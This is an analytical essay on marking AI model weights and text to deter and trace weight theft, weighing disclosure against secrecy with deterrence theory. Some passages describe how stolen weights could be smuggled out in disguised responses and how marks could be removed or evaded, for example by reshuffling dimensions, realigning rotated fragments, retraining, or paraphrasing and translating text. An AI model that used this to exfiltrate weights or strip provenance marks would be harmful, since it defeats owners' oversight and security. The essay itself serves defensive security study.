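# Deterring theft of AI model weights with marks whose method is kept secret

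## How a model's weights are marked, and what would deter a thief

Model watermarking hides an identifying mark in a trained AI model so that its owner can recognise a copy later. Computer scientists have published methods since at least 2017, mostly for use in ownership disputes. As models have become more expensive and more capable, the same marks could also help discourage theft. A thief who expects the owner to trace a stolen copy and act on the evidence may decide that the theft is not worth it.

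The argument for deterrence depends entirely on what the thief believes. If the owner never mentions a mark, the thief has no reason to worry about it, but explaining exactly how the mark works may show the thief how to remove it. How much the owner can safely reveal depends on how marks work.

### Weights and weight theft

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, contrasts closed-weight models such as Anthropic's Claude, which run on a system the company oversees, with open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own hardware and alter. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run and alter that model too.

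According to RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, the weights are the part of a model most worth stealing because they condense the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the layout the numbers fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

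Model weights are harder to smuggle out of a data centre than most stolen data because the file runs to terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a thief who has already broken into a server and hides the weights in ordinary responses to fake user accounts. Its example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, with up to 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of each response carrying stolen data. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, the paper's formula gives about 118 days to extract the whole model, or under four days if the thief first compresses it 32-fold. Assuming a 0.1% chance of detection per day, the thief escapes notice about 89% of the time without compression and more than 99% of the time with it. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, especially the detection rate. On assumptions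 like these, an owner cannot count on catching the theft in progress, which is a reason to have a safeguard that works afterwards.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models for distillation since at least late 2024. Distillation doesn't copy the original weights, so a mark in those weights doesn't carry over to the new model, but a mark in generated text can. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports finding traces of a text watermark in a model after fine-tuning (further training on new data) in which only 5% of the data was watermarked, a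 result that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

Few thefts of model weights have been confirmed. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Alper also found few known cases in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on letters from US congressman Ro Khanna to five AI companies. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt, which suggests that the public count may be incomplete.

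### Weight checks and query checks

An owner who suspects that someone is running a stolen copy of a model can look for a mark in two main ways. In a weight check, which the literature calls white-box, the owner needs the suspect file and reads the mark from the weights or from the intermediate values the model computes from them. In a query check, or black-box method, the owner only needs to send questions to the suspect model and study its answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) divides existing methods this way and works on query checks, to help providers enforce their licences.

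The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes weight checks in general terms as a pair of functions. The first slightly alters a model so that it carries a message, and the second recovers the message from the altered model. The alterations need not affect the model's behaviour. A method in *Watermarking across Modalities* relies on the fact that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same thing, for instance when a layer's internal dimensions are reordered and a matching change is made elsewhere. The owner can give each client a differently arranged copy of one model and, if a copy leaks, identify the client who received it.

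How an owner can check for a mark depends on what the thief does with the copy. The owner can check the weights directly if the thief posts the file on a public site, but can only query the model if the thief sells access through a website. Some marks require even less access. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their component networks for each token. The mark is in the weights but leaves a statistical trace in the text the model generates, so the owner can test a passage found anywhere without having the file or contacting the thief's server.

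### One mark, step by step

Brown and colleagues propose a weight-check mark, which they call a forensic watermark, meant to record where and when a copy left the owner's control.

The message, or payload, is 128 bits long and specifies the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. (The paper's detailed recipe uses only a timestamp.) Because later changes to the model will corrupt some of the bits, the owner first adds redundancy with an error-correcting code, in this case a BCH (Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem) code. The owner pads the 128 bits with zeros to 447, the code adds 64 check bits to make 511, and more zeros bring the total to 640.

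Next the owner picks a large number of weights, R, at random positions within one layer, and generates a table of random plus and minus signs with one row for each of the 640 bits and one column for each chosen weight. Every bit then nudges every chosen weight slightly up or down. The direction depends on the bit (+1 for a one, −1 for a zero) and on the sign in the table:

change to weight r = γ × (b₁S₁ᵣ + b₂S₂ᵣ + … + b₆₄₀S₆₄₀ᵣ), where γ = 6σ/√R

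Here b stands for the bits, S for the signs, and σ for the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The individual changes are small. If R were one million (a figure chosen only for illustration), a typical weight would move by about 15% of σ.

The last step protects the mark against ordinary further training. The owner runs a small batch of text (2,048 tokens) through the layer and computes the gradient, the direction in which training would push the chosen weights. The owner then subtracts the part of the mark that lies along that direction. To a first approximation, the remaining pattern neither harms the model's performance nor interferes with fine-tuning.

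To read the mark, the owner takes the same weights from the suspect file, multiplies each by its sign in the row for a given bit, and adds up the results. The nudges for that bit add together, while those for the other 639 mostly cancel, provided that R is much larger than 640. A positive total means a one and a negative total a zero. Because of the factor of 6 in γ, noise from the layer's original weights has a standard deviation of a sixth of the signal. The error-correcting code then repairs the remaining mistakes. If an unmarked model yields bits that behave like coin tosses, the chance that they decode to any valid payload is around one in 10¹⁰⁰.

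The whole procedure takes 0.1 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 processor once the weights and data are loaded. This is fast enough for an owner to mark each server's copy separately and replace the marks often. The owner can then tell from a recovered file which server it was stolen from and during what period.

Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, at learning rates from 1×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻³, and found that fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong. They conclude that the code "therefore recovers the full payload with 0 errors", but an error rate below 3% does not guarantee that. Han's lecture notes, *BCH Codes*, list how many wrong bits each code of this family can correct. At length 511, a code with 448 data bits corrects 7 errors and one with 439 corrects 8, so a code with 447 data bits can be relied on to correct 7. That is about 1.4% of the total,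 while 3% would be about 15 bits. The payload may well have come back intact in every run, if the number of wrong bits never exceeded 7.

The owner can easily fix this weakness. Of the 447 data bits, 319 are padding that the owner knows to be zero. If the code stores the data bits unchanged, as many implementations do, the owner can reset the padding to zero before decoding. Errors can then remain only in the other 192 bits, and 3% of those is about 6, just inside the limit. A code that fits the payload would work better. Han's table includes one of the same length that has 130 data bits, enough for the whole message, and corrects 55 errors, or nearly 11%.

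A larger gap is that the trial did not test deliberate removal, as Brown and colleagues state. Separate evidence addresses whether marks of this type survive a thief who knows the method. The trial also did not reproduce the attack described in the rest of their paper, in which the thief compresses the weights severely and then retrains the model to repair the damage. That retraining uses a billion tokens for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, more than 800 times the training in the watermark trial. The trial shows only that the mark adds little overhead and survives light fine-tuning that isn't meant to remove it.

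### What an owner can hide

A "secret watermark" involves at least four secrets, and the owner can keep or reveal each one separately.

The most basic secret is whether a model is marked at all. Brown and colleagues have published their scheme in full, so a thief can read how it works, but can't learn from the paper whether any particular company uses it.

The method is the general procedure for planting and reading marks. In this example it consists of the error-correcting code, the spreading of bits over many weights and the correction for the training gradient. The key is the specific positions and table of signs that the owner drew at random. Someone who knows the method but lacks the key cannot read the mark. An owner whose key leaks can draw a new one and restamp future copies in a fraction of a second, but a flaw discovered in the method exposes every model that relies on it, including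 copies already stolen.

The fourth secret is when and where the owner looks for copies, and what questions the owner uses to check them. It matters most for query checks, because the questions arrive at the thief's own server, and a thief who recognised them could refuse to answer or answer falsely. A text-only test like the one in *WoE Wrote It?* gives the thief nothing to recognise.

In January 2024, a user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, posted a language model under the name miqu-1-70b. As VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, then wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an older Mistral model. (Quantising means storing the weights at lower precision, which makes the file smaller.) His statement revealed that the model was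 marked but gave no hint of the method or key. VentureBeat does not report whether the mark led Mistral to the leaker, whom the company could have identified in other ways. The disclosure came too late to influence the leaker, though it could have warned other customers.

### The deterrence condition

Brown and colleagues present their watermark as a tool for the period after a theft: to find stolen models, learn when and where the breach happened, and pursue legal remedies. Whether it would also prevent thefts depends on the thief's sums. A thief who weighs the expected loss against the gain holds back when

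m × s × x × c × L > G

G is what the thief gains from the copy, net of the cost of stealing it, and L is the thief's loss if punished, such as damages, prison, sanctions or a ruined business. The other four terms are probabilities: m is the probability the thief assigns to the copy carrying a mark, s is the chance that a mark, if there is one, remains readable after everything the thief does to the copy, x is the chance that the owner ever examines the copy, and c is the chance that a match leads to punishment. They multiply because each assumes that the earlier events have happened.

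As an invented example, let the gain be 100 and the loss 2,000, in any currency, with s = 0.4, x = 0.3 and c = 0.5. A thief who thinks there is a 50% chance that the weights are marked (m = 0.5) faces an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 60, which is less than the gain, so the theft is profitable on average. A thief who is certain of the mark (m = 1) faces an expected loss of 120, so the theft is unprofitable on average. The expected loss equals the gain at m = 100/120, or about 0.83, so a vague suspicion of a mark is not enough to deter theft in this example.

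The formula assumes that the thief is indifferent to risk, so a small chance of a huge loss can count the same as a large chance of a modest one. It also assumes that a thief who is caught keeps the gain. It leaves out other ways of being caught, such as server logs or an informant. Where those already make the theft not worthwhile, the mark adds no deterrence.

All the terms on the left are the thief's own estimates, so a mark's power to deter depends on how robust the thief believes it is. A fragile mark that is thought to be strong deters as well as a strong one until somebody tests it. Because the terms are multiplied together, a very low value for any one of them makes the product small even if the others are high. The Mistral leak is an example of a low c. Mensch said that the culprit worked for a customer, but according to VentureBeat, Mensch did not demand that the post come down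 and left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". A thief can also push x towards zero by keeping the copy out of sight.

An owner can also raise a thief's expected loss, without disclosing anything about the mark, by making it more likely that a copy is examined. In the example, doubling that chance from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the expected loss from 60 to 120, even if the thief still gives the mark only even odds. Searching public model sites more and making more test purchases from suspicious services would help, as long as thieves know about the searching.

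Disclosure mainly affects m and s, and it can move them in opposite directions. Suppose the owner in the example proves publicly that the mark exists, which raises m from 0.5 to 1, but the proof reveals enough of the method that thieves expect to be able to remove the mark in most cases. If their estimate of its chance of survival, s, falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected loss remains 60. Once thieves are certain that the mark exists, s has to stay above one third for the theft to be unprofitable.

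## Keeping marks secret or announcing them while hiding the method

The owner of a marked model can say nothing about the mark, or can announce that it exists and keep its method and key secret. An owner who stays silent can still announce the mark later, as Mistral's chief executive did after his company's leak, but no owner can retract an announcement.

### The case for saying nothing

Brown and colleagues designed their forensic watermark for use after a theft. It works whether or not the thief knows about the mark, but it works better if the thief doesn't.

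Hiding the method makes the mark harder to remove, but a thief who knows only that a mark exists can still run the copy on private machines, keep the file off public sites and refuse to sell access to strangers. The thief might also look for an unmarked version, such as a backup or an early copy from training.

The invented example from the deterrence condition, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 2,000, shows what an owner can give up by warning thieves. A thief who has never heard of marks might estimate a 0.1 chance that the model is marked, expect to lose 12, and steal it. If the earlier estimates of survival (0.4) and examination (0.3) are right, the owner then has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% chance of reading the mark in the copy.

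Suppose the owner announces the mark instead. The thief is now certain the mark exists, and hides the copy and retrains it as a precaution. This lowers the chance of examination to 0.15 and the mark's chance of survival to 0.3. The thief's expected loss is 45, still well below 100, so the theft goes ahead. The owner's chance of reading the mark has dropped from 12% to 4.5%.

### The case for an announcement

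In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but the Americans learn of it only after a rogue general has ordered an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to describe a real problem with secret weapons. The machine guarantees retaliation, but it can't deter people who don't know it exists. Likewise, an unannounced mark may identify the thief perfectly, but it has no influence on the decision to steal.

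Identifying the thief afterwards is a poor substitute for deterrence if the harm comes from the thief having the model at all. The owner can close the breach that the mark helped identify, and perhaps sue, but can't take the file back.

The case for silence leaves out that precautions also reduce the thief's gain, since a thief who hides the copy can't sell access to it openly. If hiding the copy cuts the gain in the example from 100 to 40, the gain is smaller than the expected loss of 45. Using the copy openly also leaves the thief worse off, since a thief who is certain of the mark and takes no precautions expects to lose 120 against a gain of 100. The announcement therefore prevents the theft. If hiding leaves a gain of 60, the theft is still worthwhile, and the owner has made the thief harder to find without preventing the theft.

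The choice between keeping a mark secret and announcing it depends largely on how much a thief loses by keeping the stolen copy hidden. Someone who wants to resell access loses almost all of the copy's value, while an intelligence service that wants to study the model or use it internally loses very little. Announcing the mark therefore makes more sense against resellers than against intelligence services.

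Secrecy can also weaken a mark as a tool for identification. In *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long's later work, James Holmes, a professor of maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe a related problem: so few people in government may know about a secret programme that others can't account for it in their plans. Similarly, if a company tells only a handful of engineers about its marks, the people who investigate a suspicious model may not know to look for them.

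### How states handle secret capabilities

Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary learns about them. For example, while a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, a technique for disabling North Korean missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not, because North Korea can fix the flaw.

A state that wants to deter with such a capability can fail in several ways. If it says nothing, the adversary doesn't know about the capability and so isn't deterred by it, as with the secret Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. If it only claims to have the capability, the adversary may not believe it, just as General Turgidson dismisses the machine as "an obvious commie trick". If it proves the claim with a demonstration, the adversary may learn enough to develop countermeasures, and the state then loses both the capability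 and the deterrence.

In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet ballistic-missile submarines very successfully, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away. According to Green and Long, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover even some of its tracking ability.

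They propose deciding what to reveal by considering how replaceable the capability is and how easily the particular adversary can counter it. A state should hide a capability that it can't replace and that the adversary can easily counter. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources, for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

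Revealing a capability is safer when the state can replace it and the adversary will be slow to counter it. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the change.

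In *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, 2020), Green and Long reach a similar conclusion about peacetime rivalry. They find that states are more likely to signal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond. According to Holmes's summary, they argue that earlier scholarship concentrated on crises and wars, where secrecy is most valuable. Companies and the thieves who target them are in something closer to a long peacetime competition, with many attempts spread over years. But crises can also favour disclosure. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu write that states may reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a dangerous standoff, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The last case is closest to that of an owner who doubts that its defences will keep a thief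 out.

Green and Long also suggest that a state can avoid the trade-off, at least for a time, by revealing what a capability does while concealing, or lying about, how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked. It also allegedly fed them misleading technical information, using French intelligence about what the KGB was looking for. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

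The stealth case is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin. Much of the account of the deception comes from someone who helped design it. The CIA's failure to find a countermeasure might mean that stealth was difficult to counter, regardless of what the Soviets had been told. Green and Long say only that the partial disclosure "may have bolstered deterrence".

### The critics

Holmes mainly criticizes Green and Long for blurring the difference between a tool and what its owner can do with it. He argues that strategists who separate the two don't have to choose between concealing and revealing. A navy can convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a given distance while withholding the technical details of the missile. This is similar to the stealth option but doesn't involve lying.

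Holmes also cites Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the adversary's belief in both, which resembles the deterrence condition for marks. Holmes's example is the late Cold War at sea, where Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while the American ships were better but looked less impressive because they kept their missiles in silos inside the hull. Marks have this problem in an extreme form because they are invisible.

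David Allison and Stephen Herzog also replied to the 2020 article, and the journal printed their reply with Green and Long's answer as *Correspondence* (2020). Its subtitle, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, identifies the issue as the danger that technology spreads. That danger matters for marks because Green and Long's second test concerns one target adversary, whereas a company faces many. A disclosure meant to deter a commercial thief also reaches intelligence services, and if one of them works out how to remove the mark, its removal tool may leak to everyone else.

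Thomas Mahnken, who heads a US defence research institute, is more enthusiastic about disclosure. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, warns that rivals who discount real but classified capabilities may become overconfident and use force. He adds several questions to Green and Long's, including how much effort the rival needs to counter the capability and how quickly its owner can take the next step. He also sees a benefit in provoking countermeasures, because the rival has to pay for them. (His proposals include hinting at capabilities that don't exist, which is a form of bluffing.)

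An announced mark might impose costs in this way by making thieves pay to clean their copies, but those costs could be small. The retraining that Brown and colleagues used to repair a severely compressed model took only about 0.01% as much data as the original training. If such retraining also erases a mark, which they didn't test, a thief who compressed the weights to smuggle them out would already be paying for it.

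### Applying the tests to weight marks

If a mark's key leaks, the owner can replace it with almost no effort. Replacing a leaked method takes more work, but there are several to choose from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes schemes that write a signature into the weights during training, place signals in the values a model computes as it runs, or align the mark with statistical properties of the finished weights, such as their typical size.

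An owner can easily replace the marks in future copies, but none of these replacements helps with a copy that a thief already has. The United States could, with years of work, learn to track the same submarines again, but an owner can't put a new mark in a stolen file.

Planting several marks by different methods reduces this problem. Suppose the owner publishes one method and keeps another secret, and a thief can remove the published mark 80% of the time and the secret one 60% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, both marks disappear in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases. At least one survives in the other 52%, compared with 20% for the published mark alone. In the earlier example, a thief certain of being marked stayed away as long as the chance of survival was above one third. But the second mark only deters a thief who suspects it is there, and the two removal attempts may not be independent,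 since one thorough round of retraining could damage both marks.

The second test, how easily the adversary can counter the capability, generally favours hiding the method. A thief has the file offline, can work on it unobserved for months, and, unlike an air-defence force, needs no approval from a slow bureaucracy. But how much knowing the method helps a thief varies greatly from one mark to another. The mark that identifies each client by the order of a model's internal dimensions should survive ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves the order alone. A thief who knows the method, though, can presumably erase the client's identity by shuffling the dimensions again, without hurting the model's performance. Like CANOPY WING, this mark is easy to counter once the method is known, so its owner has good reason to keep the method secret.

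Brown and colleagues show how this can happen with a different safeguard, which keeps rotating the weights on a server into equivalent forms so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief who knows about the rotations can use a standard matrix calculation to bring the fragments into a common form. When the researchers tried this on one layer and placed it in a smaller model, a few dozen training steps were enough to recover useful weights. Recovering the whole model was much harder.

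Their forensic watermark reveals less, because it spreads each bit over many randomly chosen weights. Someone who knows the method but not the key doesn't know which weights to change, and must disturb a great many to be confident of removing the mark. An owner who wants to publish a method would do better to choose one like this, provided that it withstands deliberate attempts to remove it.

Announcing only that a mark exists doesn't reveal how to erase it, but it gives the thief a reason to hide the copy. Holmes describes a similar response by the Soviets, who kept their missile submarines in protected waters close to home as Western methods of hunting submarines improved. They lost little by doing so because their missiles had longer ranges. A thief who can get everything it wants from the model in private also loses little by hiding the copy.

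The stealth option is harder to imitate with marks. An adversary can notice the effects of an aircraft's ability to evade radar, but a mark has no visible effect until the owner catches a copy and names its source. Few thefts have been confirmed, so owners rarely get to demonstrate a mark this way, and doing so carries a risk. A thief who can find out whether the owner still recognises a copy after each alteration can keep altering it until the owner doesn't. Owners who want to demonstrate a mark therefore need to control who may run the check and how often.

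### An announced mark: Claude's text

The best-documented recent case of an announced mark with a secret key concerns the text a model writes rather than its weights. On 14 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that future Claude models would watermark their text. Its statement, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), explains that a language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one using a random number. The watermark instead calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The words still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage matches the choices the key would have produced.

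Anthropic has disclosed that its mark exists and most of how it works, which are the first two of the four secrets that a mark's owner can keep. It says the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes as open source. The words "a version of" leave some details private, and the key is secret. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is so far available only to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, news media and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need it for legal compliance, although the company plans to widen access. Restricting access also makes it harder for someone to edit a passage repeatedly until the detector no longer responds.

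Anthropic says it adopted its mark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required AI providers serving the EU market to mark generated content. Deterring theft was not the purpose. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* also attributes the wider adoption of marks largely to regulators, including textGrain, which OpenAI introduced in October. Companies had been reluctant to mark text because they thought users preferred untraceable text. Since the law requires the mark, Anthropic could hardly have kept its existence secret.

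Anthropic acknowledges that the mark is also easy to defeat. Light editing probably leaves it in place, but a complete rewrite removes it, and it is weak in short passages, computer code and factual statements where only one word will do. Passing the text through several models, or translating it into another language and back, are simpler evasions mentioned by Hindustan Times. Green and Long's second test would favor concealing such a capability. Openness is tolerable here because most Claude users have no strong reason to remove the mark, and a check that catches the careless majority is still useful. Weight thieves are few, have put great effort into the theft and have strong reason to be careful, so openness about text marking is weak evidence that the same policy would suit weights.

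The text mark probably wouldn't identify a stolen copy of Claude either. Anthropic says it applies the mark "at the model level", meaning that it appears whichever Claude product a customer uses. But as Anthropic describes it, the mark works by changing the source of randomness used to choose the next word, and whoever runs the weights controls that step. Anthropic also says on its help page that the mark may be unreliable on several older models when customers change the settings for choosing words, which fits this reading. A thief who ran stolen weights with an ordinary random number generator would most likely produce unmarked text.

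The mark could be more useful against distillation. *Вотермарки в LLM*, an article in the Russian technology magazine Xakep, notes that models trained on Claude's output may reproduce its watermark in their own text. It suggests that this could expose Chinese developers who copy Claude this way in the short term, but would later make it harder to tell which model wrote a given text. A company that announces a text mark therefore also warns distillers, who can paraphrase the text before training on it.

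Even a match may not be enough for a court. Hindustan Times reports that researchers then at Northern University in Bangladesh examined three text-watermarking systems and concluded that none was statistically certain enough to serve as forensic evidence in an American courtroom. That would make distillers think punishment less likely, however well they understood the mark. Checking a model's weights can give stronger evidence, because a mark in the weights can carry a long coded message that an unmarked model is very unlikely to contain by accident.

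### What developers say about marking their weights

No leading developer is known to have publicly claimed to mark its weights, apart from Mistral, which said its leaked model was watermarked. This is only weak evidence that no other claim exists, because a sentence in a long security policy or a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) could easily go unnoticed.

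Developers talk publicly about protecting weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that every policy it examined includes a commitment to secure the weights of the developer's more dangerous models against theft by increasingly sophisticated adversaries. Anthropic says in *Security controls including securing model weights* that it shares some of its security steps in the hope of advancing public discussion and encouraging regulation. It is therefore already normal to publish part of a security programme and withhold the rest, and a developer could mention marks in such a document without describing any method.

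The lack of such a line is hard to interpret. These commitments are about keeping thieves out, and a mark becomes useful only after a thief has got in, so a developer could leave marks out of its policy without having decided whether to use them. A developer that marks nothing would publish the same documents as one that marks every copy and agrees with the case for secrecy. A thief who reads them therefore has no reason to think that a particular company's weights are marked, other than Brown and colleagues' finding that marking would cost little.

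## Deliberate ambiguity and bluffing

An owner whose public documents never mention marks leaves thieves unsure whether its weights carry them, even if it doesn't intend to. Under a policy of deliberate ambiguity, the owner neither confirms nor denies that its weights are marked. It may even invite the question, for instance by publishing research on marking without saying whether it uses the results. An owner bluffs when it claims to have marks that don't exist, or claims that its marks survive better than they do.

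Ambiguity has no effect until the thief starts to worry about marks, whereas the plain secrecy discussed earlier works best if the thief has never thought about them.

### What doubt can do

Ambiguity takes little effort, since the owner does not have to prove that the marks work or let an outsider examine them. It also reveals nothing about the method. Because deterrence depends on the thief's estimate of the risk, doubt can deter even when the marks are poor or absent.

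In the running example, a thief who gives the mark even odds expects to lose 60. That is enough to deter anyone who stands to gain less than 60, but the thief in the example stands to gain 100 and would have to be at least 83% sure of the mark to be deterred. An owner who refuses to confirm anything will struggle to make a thief that sure. Ambiguity is therefore better suited to deterring people with little to gain, such as a customer's employee tempted to post a file online, who may also fear ruin more than the formula allows.

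Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, worked out when this kind of doubt can last. In their model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one without knowing whether the small power paid for a weapons programme or whether the programme succeeded. The small power can admit inspectors, who would reveal whether it is armed, or refuse them. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

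If inspections reveal everything, opportunists attack any country without weapons, so in the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, every small power tries to arm. If nobody inspects, some opportunists hold back for fear of hidden weapons. This ambiguity gives an unarmed country part of the protection of an armed one, so it has less reason to buy weapons.

Ambiguity can only partly replace arming. If no small power ever armed, opportunists would know it and attack, so enough countries must really arm to keep opportunists unsure. Even then, some opportunists attack, and sometimes their target turns out to be armed. Full disclosure would have prevented those mistakes.

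Much of this carries over to marks. A developer that leaves its weights unmarked and keeps thieves guessing depends on other developers marking theirs. If thieves learned that hardly anyone did, the uncertainty would protect nobody. In the model, secret weapons still help a country defend itself once attacked, just as a secret mark still helps an owner identify a stolen copy, so there is a reason to acquire either one quietly. Thieves also resemble the three kinds of big power. A thief who would steal a model even if it were marked is a hawk, and no disclosure policy affects that decision.

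In the model, a small power that shows its weapons also risks looking like the kind that might pass them to terrorists, which could provoke an attack. Baliga and Sjöström note that without this fear, the only stable outcome is full disclosure, because armed countries would show their weapons and everyone would take a refusal as a sign that a country was unarmed. Owners of strong marks have a different reason for secrecy, which is that proving a mark's strength may help thieves remove it. If owners could prove it without that risk, they would gain by doing so, and thieves would infer that the remaining owners had weak marks or none. Ambiguity about marks should therefore last only as long as proving their strength carries that risk.

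### Iraq before 2003

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the best-documented case of a state that cultivated doubt about weapons it no longer had. In *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*, Charles Duelfer, who was special adviser to the director of central intelligence, recounts that the director and the US defence secretary set up a special team to investigate Iraq's weapons programmes after the regime fell. The team worked from May 2003 to September 2004.

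Duelfer reported that Saddam wanted the world to believe he had more capability than he did, according to PBS (2004). According to the team's findings in *Regime Strategic Intent*, he wanted this because he believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of them had stopped the US-led coalition from pressing on after it freed Kuwait in 1991. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime which found that Saddam told his inner circle the weapons were gone, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought that would embolden his enemies. So Iraq assured the United Nations that it had destroyed its weapons but, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear*, kept the United States, Israel, Iran and even Saddam's own generals guessing.

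Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons convinced American intelligence, which had far greater resources than a commercial thief, that the weapons existed. But that belief didn't deter the United States, which invaded in 2003 partly because of it. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a similar situation, in which a country faces one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity makes sense depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Iran was the first kind of adversary for Iraq, and the United States turned out to be the second.

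Suspicion that Iraq had banned weapons helped lead to the 2003 invasion, but a suspected mark gives nobody a reason to steal a model. Iraq had built and used chemical weapons, so its enemies could readily believe it still had some. No leading AI developer is known to have caught a thief with a mark, so an ambiguous hint from one would be much less credible. Iraq's case also doesn't establish whether ambiguity deters. Iran did not attack again, but it may have had other reasons, and much of what investigators know about Saddam's motives comes from officials in American custody.

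### Why a free claim tells the thief nothing

An owner who wants a thief to be 83% sure that the weights are marked might announce that they are. Economists study claims like this with signalling games, in which one player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it, revises an earlier belief, and acts. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither player would gain by acting differently and the receiver's beliefs match what senders do.

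In a separating equilibrium, the two types of sender choose different messages, so the receiver can tell which type sent the message. In a pooling equilibrium, both types choose the same message, and the receiver learns nothing from it. In intermediate cases, one type sometimes imitates the other. Economists call messages cheap talk when false ones are as easy to send as true ones.

A thief learns nothing from the claim "our weights are marked" if developers can make it falsely without penalty. Suppose that half of all developers mark their weights but all of them claim to. The thief still assigns a probability of 0.5 to any particular developer's weights being marked, so the expected loss stays at 60 and the theft is still worthwhile.

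The claim becomes informative if only some unmarked developers make it. Let q be the share of developers that mark and b the share of unmarked ones that bluff. By Bayes' rule, a thief who hears the claim should believe it with probability

m = q / (q + (1 − q) × b)

If half of developers mark their weights (q = 0.5), the claim reaches the 0.83 required to deter this thief only if at most 20% of unmarked developers bluff (b ≤ 0.2), since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. This limit depends heavily on how common real marks are. If three quarters of developers mark their weights, 60% of the rest can bluff, but if only a quarter do, the limit falls to about 7%. Once five in six mark their weights, the claim deters the thief even if all the others bluff.

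A claim that takes no effort to make does not itself keep bluffing within these limits. As long as the claim deters thieves, each remaining unmarked developer gains by making it. Once too many have done so, it stops working for all of them, including those telling the truth. Honest claims also harm developers who stay silent. If every marked developer announced its marks, a thief would infer that the silent ones had none and would prefer to target them.

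### Bluffs that leak

A developer that falsely claims to mark its weights may be found out. A former employee may talk, or a thief inside the network may find no trace of the code, staff or stored keys that marking would need. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds this possibility to the standard signaling game by giving the receiver an imperfect detector that sounds an alarm when the sender deceives.

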